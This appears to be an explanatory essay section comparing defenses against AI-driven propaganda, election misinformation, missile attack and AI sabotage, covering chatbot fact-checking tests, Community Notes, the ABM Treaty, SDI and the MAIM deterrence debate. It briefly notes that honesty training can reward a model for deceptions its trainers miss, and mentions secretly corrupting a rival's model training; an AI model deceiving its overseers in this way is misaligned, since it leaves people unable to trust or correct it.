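Propagandists can use the same skill. In the 76,977-person experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.8 points more persuasive, whichever position it had to argue. Better models will help defenders more than propagandists if it is easier to persuade people of true things than false ones, but Bengio and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know whether it is.

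Laboratory results may also overstate the effect. Outside an experiment, people can stop reading, they hear other opinions, and they may face consequences for being wrong.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Many people already use chatbots to check what they read. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. When one question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

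Overall, the chatbots debunked the stories roughly three quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than either. Google objected that the questions were unusual and that some answers counted as failures gave useful context. That context sometimes came late, as when Meta's chatbot repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

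Chatbots did less well on voting. Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, NPR reported that they were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The figures come from a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9 percent could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three and ChatGPT in one in ten. In Spanish, 32 percent of voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

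Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the public website.

Differences in sources probably explain much of the gap between the two tests. Professional fact-checkers had already written about the foreign propaganda, whereas voting rules vary from place to place and change often. NPR cites work by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools make more mistakes where reliable sources are scarce. Schaul and Duncan (2026) found a worse version of this problem in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. When the Washington Post asked six chatbots for more than 3,000 local voter guides, errors often came from websites that also seemed to be AI-made. One chatbot listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist.

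### How much can get through

Epistemic defense does fairly well on most of the five questions for comparing defenses. Once someone has written a fact-check, a chatbot can repeat it to millions of people at almost no cost. Researchers can test detectors on fakes that are circulating now, which nobody can do with an enemy's decoys. Testing the effect on beliefs is harder, partly because it would be unethical to deceive people on a large scale as an experiment. Attackers adapt quickly, often without trying, because companies keep releasing better video generators for ordinary customers.

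The greatest advantage over missile defense is that most leakage is tolerable. Missile defense has to stop nearly every warhead aimed at a city, but one more false post rarely changes much, and a correction the next day can still do some good.

Some lies cause harm before anyone can correct them. A faked voice can persuade a company to send money within minutes, and a voter given the wrong polling date may not learn the right one until after the election. If 100,000 people each asked a chatbot one question about how to vote, a 5.9 percent error rate would give 5,900 of them a potentially misleading answer. Many would check elsewhere or already know the right answer, but some elections are decided by fewer than 5,900 votes. Defenders could reasonably concentrate on these time-sensitive cases, which also tend to have an official answer.

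### Who decides what is false

People agree that an incoming warhead is an attack, but they often disagree about whether a political claim is a lie, an exaggeration or an unpopular truth. A defense against deception can therefore suppress honest speech or mislead people itself.

A fact-checker repeats the mistakes of the authority it relies on. In *d/acc*, Buterin blames centralized judgment for the years the World Health Organization took to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air. An AI that treated the organization's early statements as settled would have told everyone who asked that a correct claim was false. When missile defense fails, it usually lets an attack through, whereas a fact-checker that fails in this way misleads the people it is meant to protect.

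Governments can also influence the checker. NPR describes a study in *Nature* that found AI models gave more favorable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, apparently because of the government's control over Chinese-language media. The study found the same pattern for other countries with little press freedom.

Even measuring errors requires judgments that people can dispute. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36 percent of chatbots' election answers contained a factual error. When the company also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90 percent failed. Much of that jump depends on what Forum AI considers biased. Gardner's figure for clear factual errors was 5.1 percent across all the questions in the nonprofit's sample, but the two studies used different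 questions, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The nonprofit's choice of questions is also open to dispute, because it tested attack lines aimed at Democratic candidates and lists no matching set for Republicans. This doesn't affect its results on voting rules, but it gives Republicans a reason to distrust the rest.

Developers could train models to say only true things, but someone would have to define truth first. Bengio and colleagues warn that such training can also reward a model for deceptions too subtle for its trainers to notice. Manipulation is hard to define too, since researchers disagree about where honest persuasion ends. A strict rule against it might have blocked the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

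Community Notes, on the social network X, tries to avoid appointing a judge. Users write short corrections to posts, and other users rate them. A simple majority would let the larger political camp win, so the system estimates how much of each rating comes from the rater's politics:

expected rating = average + rater's generosity + (rater's leaning × note's leaning) + note's helpfulness

X shows a note only if its helpfulness score is high. A note scores high when people on both sides rate it well, and low when one side loves it and the other rejects it, because the raters' leanings explain that split.

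Buterin considers Community Notes one of the successes of defensive technology, because it works among people who distrust each other and gives no central authority the final word. It is slower than an automatic detector, so a post can spread widely while raters are still deciding. Agreement across political camps also does not guarantee accuracy, since both sides can share a mistake. A correct note on a bitterly disputed subject may never win enough support from the side it contradicts.

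## How rivals respond to a defense

A fact-check or an air filter gives a foreign government little reason to build more weapons. A missile defense can, even if its owner has no plan to attack, because a rival may doubt that it could still retaliate after a first strike. Nuclear deterrence depends on that ability to strike back:

warheads that get through in retaliation = total warheads × share that survives a first strike − warheads the defense can stop

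Suppose a country has 400 warheads and its rival's defense can stop 36. If the country fires them all, 364 get through, so the defense hardly matters. But if the rival attacks first and destroys 90 percent of the warheads on the ground, only 40 are left to retaliate, and the same defense stops all but four. The defense is much more useful to a government that strikes first than to one that waits.

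To get 40 warheads through again, the country would need a total of 760. It would have to add 360 warheads to offset a defense that can stop 36. If it then struck first, 724 warheads could get through, compared with 400 before the rival built any defense. The country could instead keep its 400 warheads and put more of its missiles on trucks or submarines, so that 19 percent survived a first strike by the rival instead of 10 percent.

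Moric considers such a successful first strike unlikely. But military planners must prepare years ahead for a defense whose quality they can't measure, so they tend to assume it will work. Peters argues that a defense that only seems to work can deter an enemy. If so, it can also alarm one. Deaile argues in *Missile Defense Reimagined* that the United States has avoided threatening Russia's and China's ability to retaliate because it has kept its interceptors few and made that limit public. Golden Dome's stated goal of stopping attacks by both countries weakens that reassurance.

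### Multiple warheads and the ABM Treaty

American planners reacted similarly to Soviet defenses. In 1961 the president's scientific advisers worried that American missiles might not reliably get through after 1963. Engineers worked on decoys and chaff, but by 1967 officials had realized that releasing these precisely required a final stage that could maneuver. That stage could also aim several real warheads at separate targets, an arrangement called MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles).

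CSIS describes how multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) overtook decoys. Pen-X, an influential 1965 Pentagon study, favored multiple warheads, with chaff and other countermeasures in a supporting role. Decoys and chaff were bulky and could triple the weight of a missile's payload. Extra warheads cost about as much, were more certain to get through, and could each destroy a target. The United States deployed its first MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed within about five years.

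American officials suspected that a Soviet system near Tallinn, in Estonia, was a missile defense, but it was built to shoot down aircraft, so part of the threat they perceived did not exist. MIRV, which put several independently targeted warheads on one missile, also appealed to the military because it let them cover more targets without buying more missiles.

MIRV also made a first strike more tempting. If destroying a silo takes two warheads, an attacker with single-warhead missiles must use two missiles to destroy one. If both sides' missiles carry ten warheads each, one missile can destroy five silos containing 50 warheads.

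In June 1967, Robert McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defenses. The argument for limits was that if neither side could block retaliation, neither would gain much by striking first or need extra missiles to overcome a defense. By McNamara's account, Kosygin angrily replied that defense was moral and offense was not. Five years later, Soviet leaders accepted the argument for limits and signed the ABM Treaty.

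The treaty worked only partly. An agreement signed the same day froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries kept adding warheads through the 1970s. Limiting defenses removed one reason for the buildup, but the military still wanted warheads for more targets.

### The Soviet answer to SDI

Soviet scientists proposed an "asymmetric response" to Reagan's program, which meant defeating it without building a copy. Yevgeny Velikhov and two colleagues described this in a 1986 book, and former officials later said it reflected official thinking well. According to Stein and colleagues, the plan was to attack the defense itself and also change the Soviet missile force. The Soviet Union could build more missiles, add unarmed ones to draw fire, or use flatter flight paths that spent less time in space. Chinese diplomats and military specialists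 reportedly planned to do the same and called it the "Andropov solution" after the Soviet leader.

Velikhov's group listed ground-based lasers, space mines and small, fast anti-satellite rockets as ways to attack the defense. In March 1990 Roger Speed of Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory where Brilliant Pebbles originated, calculated that undefended Pebbles would cost about 40 times as much as such rockets. The anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have since tested are probably much more expensive than the ones in Speed's study, but they would have to cost about 40 times as much for the two sides' spending to be equal.

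An attacker would need to destroy only a small part of the constellation. In Stein and colleagues' model, stopping four North Korean missiles requires 1,080 interceptors, but only about four of them are within reach at any moment. Shooting those down would open a gap for a few minutes, though it would also warn Washington that an attack was coming. The defender could add satellites to protect the interceptors, but Moric points out that this would multiply the cost. Brilliant Pebbles therefore had trouble meeting Nitze's survival test as well as his cost test.

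In February 2026 North Korea's ruling party made "special assets for attacking adversary satellites" one of its goals. Stein and colleagues suspect these could be nuclear-armed, because a nuclear explosion can disable a satellite without a direct hit. American officials say Russia is developing a nuclear weapon to place in low orbit, where one explosion could damage many countries' satellites.

### Reagan's offer to share

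Reagan thought he could remove Soviet fears by sharing the technology, because if both countries had working defenses, neither would need to fear a first strike. He raised the idea within days of announcing SDI in March 1983 and repeated it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986.

Gorbachev didn't believe Reagan's promise to share SDI. According to the American record of the Reykjavik meeting, he said that the United States wouldn't even share oil-drilling equipment, digitally guided machine tools or milking machines. The American government did restrict exports of technology much less sensitive than SDI's, and a later president could have withdrawn the promise after the United States deployed its system. Soviet officials also feared that weapons in orbit could be used to attack.

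Reagan seems to have meant his offer to share SDI technology with the Soviets, but carrying it out would have been very hard. A country that knows how a defense tells warheads from decoys can design better decoys, so the Pentagon had good reason to keep the most useful details secret. The Reykjavik talks broke down when Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

### How much missile defense caused

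The United States left the ABM Treaty on June 13, 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But START II had never taken effect, and three weeks earlier the two presidents had signed a new treaty to reduce deployed warheads, so the declaration may have been less of a direct response than its timing suggests. Russia didn't begin a rapid buildup.

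Russia responded more clearly with its new weapon designs. In March 2018 President Putin presented several weapons and blamed the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty for them. They included a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Sarmat ICBM and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to strike coastal cities. Poseidon would avoid missile defenses by traveling underwater. An ordinary ICBM is faster and better tested, so the drone makes most sense for a country worried about interceptors, though prestige and bargaining may have mattered too.

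Other Russian projects fit the theory less well. Russia approved the Topol-M in 2000, two years before the withdrawal, and that missile was reportedly designed to burn faster than its predecessor. Russia's Peresvet laser, deployed with at least five mobile missile divisions by 2019, dazzles spy satellites so that they can't find the missiles. The laser could also be used against interceptor satellites, but Russia would want to hide its missiles whether or not the United States had a defense.

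China has tested a weapon that enters orbit for part of its flight, which lets it approach from directions that American radars cover poorly. It has also built about 320 missile silos in three fields that outsiders discovered in 2021. So many silos are hard to explain as a response to GMD, which could stop at most 11 warheads if it fired four interceptors at each. A country that expected to lose 90 percent of its missiles in a first strike would need 110 more single-warhead missiles to offset the loss of those 11 warheads. This is a rough figure, and Chinese planners may have been preparing for a much larger American defense. But Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official, thinks China built the fields to upset American nuclear planning.

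Moric, a strong critic of missile defense, accepts that it isn't the only reason for the Russian and Chinese weapons programs, and says it also gives both governments a pretext for them. That seems right. Defenses probably influenced what kinds of weapons rivals built more than how many they built. This influence can also outlast the defense. Bateman finds in *The "Golden Dome"* that SDI shaped Russian and Chinese work on countermeasures well into this century, long after the program ended.

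### Defenses that can protect rivals too

A published software patch works as well in Moscow or Beijing as in Washington. When a company fixes a flaw, Russia may lose a way to spy on American computers, but it can still retaliate with nuclear missiles. Open standards for screening DNA orders or signing photographs also become more useful as more countries adopt them. Reagan's offer to share missile defense technology required the Soviets to trust his promise, whereas anyone can inspect a published patch or an open standard.

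Vaccines are usually similar, but a secret vaccine may not be. A government that developed a contagious weapon and secretly vaccinated its own people would have less to fear from using it. The vaccine would then work like a missile defense supporting a first strike. Publishing the vaccine and letting other countries make it would remove the advantage.

AI models that find software flaws are harder to share safely, because attackers can use them too. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says such capabilities "can empower attackers and defenders alike", and the company hopes defenders will gain a permanent advantage. It has therefore had to choose who counts as a defender, and picked partners for whom an attack on their software could cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This puts the models where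 they can protect the most users, but a small country's tax office or power company may not qualify.

Even US allies had to wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was set to become the first EU body with access in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries and foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended both models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Some Glasswing partners kept the older Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

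The ban probably did little direct damage, because Washington lifted it in less than three weeks. But it showed foreign governments that they could lose access to a defensive tool overnight, which gives them a reason to build their own. Those tools could also find flaws in American software.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts a more dangerous response to AI itself. It argues that if one country came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than wait to see how that country used it. It also argues that fear of sabotage would discourage every country from trying to get far ahead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

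The sabotage could start with secretly corrupting a model's training and escalate to cyberattacks or strikes on data centers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea and lists weapons a superintelligence might produce, including an advanced missile defense. A country that could reliably stop nuclear retaliation would no longer have to fear it. Soviet leaders worried that SDI would put the United States in that position.

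MAIM's threat to attack a rival's AI project may not be believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Threats might not stop a determined country either, because giving up its project would leave it about as badly off as having the project destroyed. Mazarr also thinks that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no obvious moment to attack. He warns that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when stability came from neither side being able to win by striking first.

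Spies might also misjudge how close a rival was. Jason Ross Arnold notes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025, partly because it relied on better algorithms instead of more chips. Algorithms don't show up in satellite photos the way data centers do. If dangerously advanced projects are rare, most of a spy agency's alarms could be false, as with fake-image detectors. Acting on every alarm would then mean attacking mostly harmless projects.

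Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without their plan. They want governments to agree on warnings, inspections and a ladder of smaller steps before any serious attack. They would treat fully automated AI research as a reason for sabotage, and they expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. This fairly answers the charge that they have no clear threshold, but it doesn't help much if a rival can't tell whether the threshold has been crossed.

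The two sides also disagree about protecting AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavily protecting them against sabotage could look like a drastic escalation. Their reasoning resembles the ABM Treaty's, since both rely on leaving something vulnerable. Mazarr would instead hide, disperse and harden parts of the AI industry, and promise not to attack anyone else's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor making the industry more resilient. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage with cyberattacks, rivals would have only missile strikes left to threaten.

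Which side is right depends partly on what the protected computers do. During the Cold War, defending missile silos was relatively reassuring because it preserved a country's ability to retaliate without shielding its cities. Defending the computers that run hospitals and power grids is a similarly modest aim. But rivals can reasonably fear a bunker for a project that could give one country overwhelming power.

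### Agreements on AI

Governments have begun to discuss limits. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents after a summit in Washington in September 2026. They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could reduce the risk from false alarms, because one government could ask the other about a suspicious event before responding to it.

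In Shenzhen that November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The United States was tightening a ban on Chinese companies at the same time, so Chinese officials could object much as Gorbachev did about milking machines.

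Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
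- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. This offer is more credible than Reagan's, because Britain can teach others to test models without giving them a powerful one. Getting countries to let outsiders examine their best systems is harder. The fourth aim could also conflict with sharing, since governments disagree about who the bad actors are. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs both the United States and China.

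Compliance would be harder to check for AI than it was for missile defense. The United States could use satellites to count Soviet launchers and spot large radars, and in 1983 it found a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989. Satellite images can't show whether a person is really in control of an AI system. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tracking the location of AI chips and inspecting data centers, which could at least show where the largest projects are.

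### Which defenses are most likely to provoke a response

A defense provokes rivals most if it would help its owner attack first and escape retaliation, and least if it still works when rivals have it too. The table applies these two tests.

| Defense | Does it make attacking first safer? | Does it still work if rivals have it? | Chance of provoking a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published patches and open standards | Hardly | Yes | Low |
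| Air filters and shared vaccines | Hardly, if rivals have them too | Yes | Low |
| Secret vaccine against a country's own weapon | Yes | Yes, but sharing removes the advantage | High if discovered |
| Flaw-finding AI with restricted access | Yes, because it can also attack | Partly, since rivals can also use it to attack | Moderate to high |
| Heavily protected superintelligence project | Possibly | Disputed | High |
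| AI that improves missile defense or finds mobile missiles | Yes | Yes, but each side's retaliation becomes less certain | High |

The owner of a flaw-finding model can make it less threatening by promptly reporting flaws, including those in software that rivals use. Rivals can install the patches and confirm that the flaws are fixed, but they have no way to check how many others the owner has kept secret.
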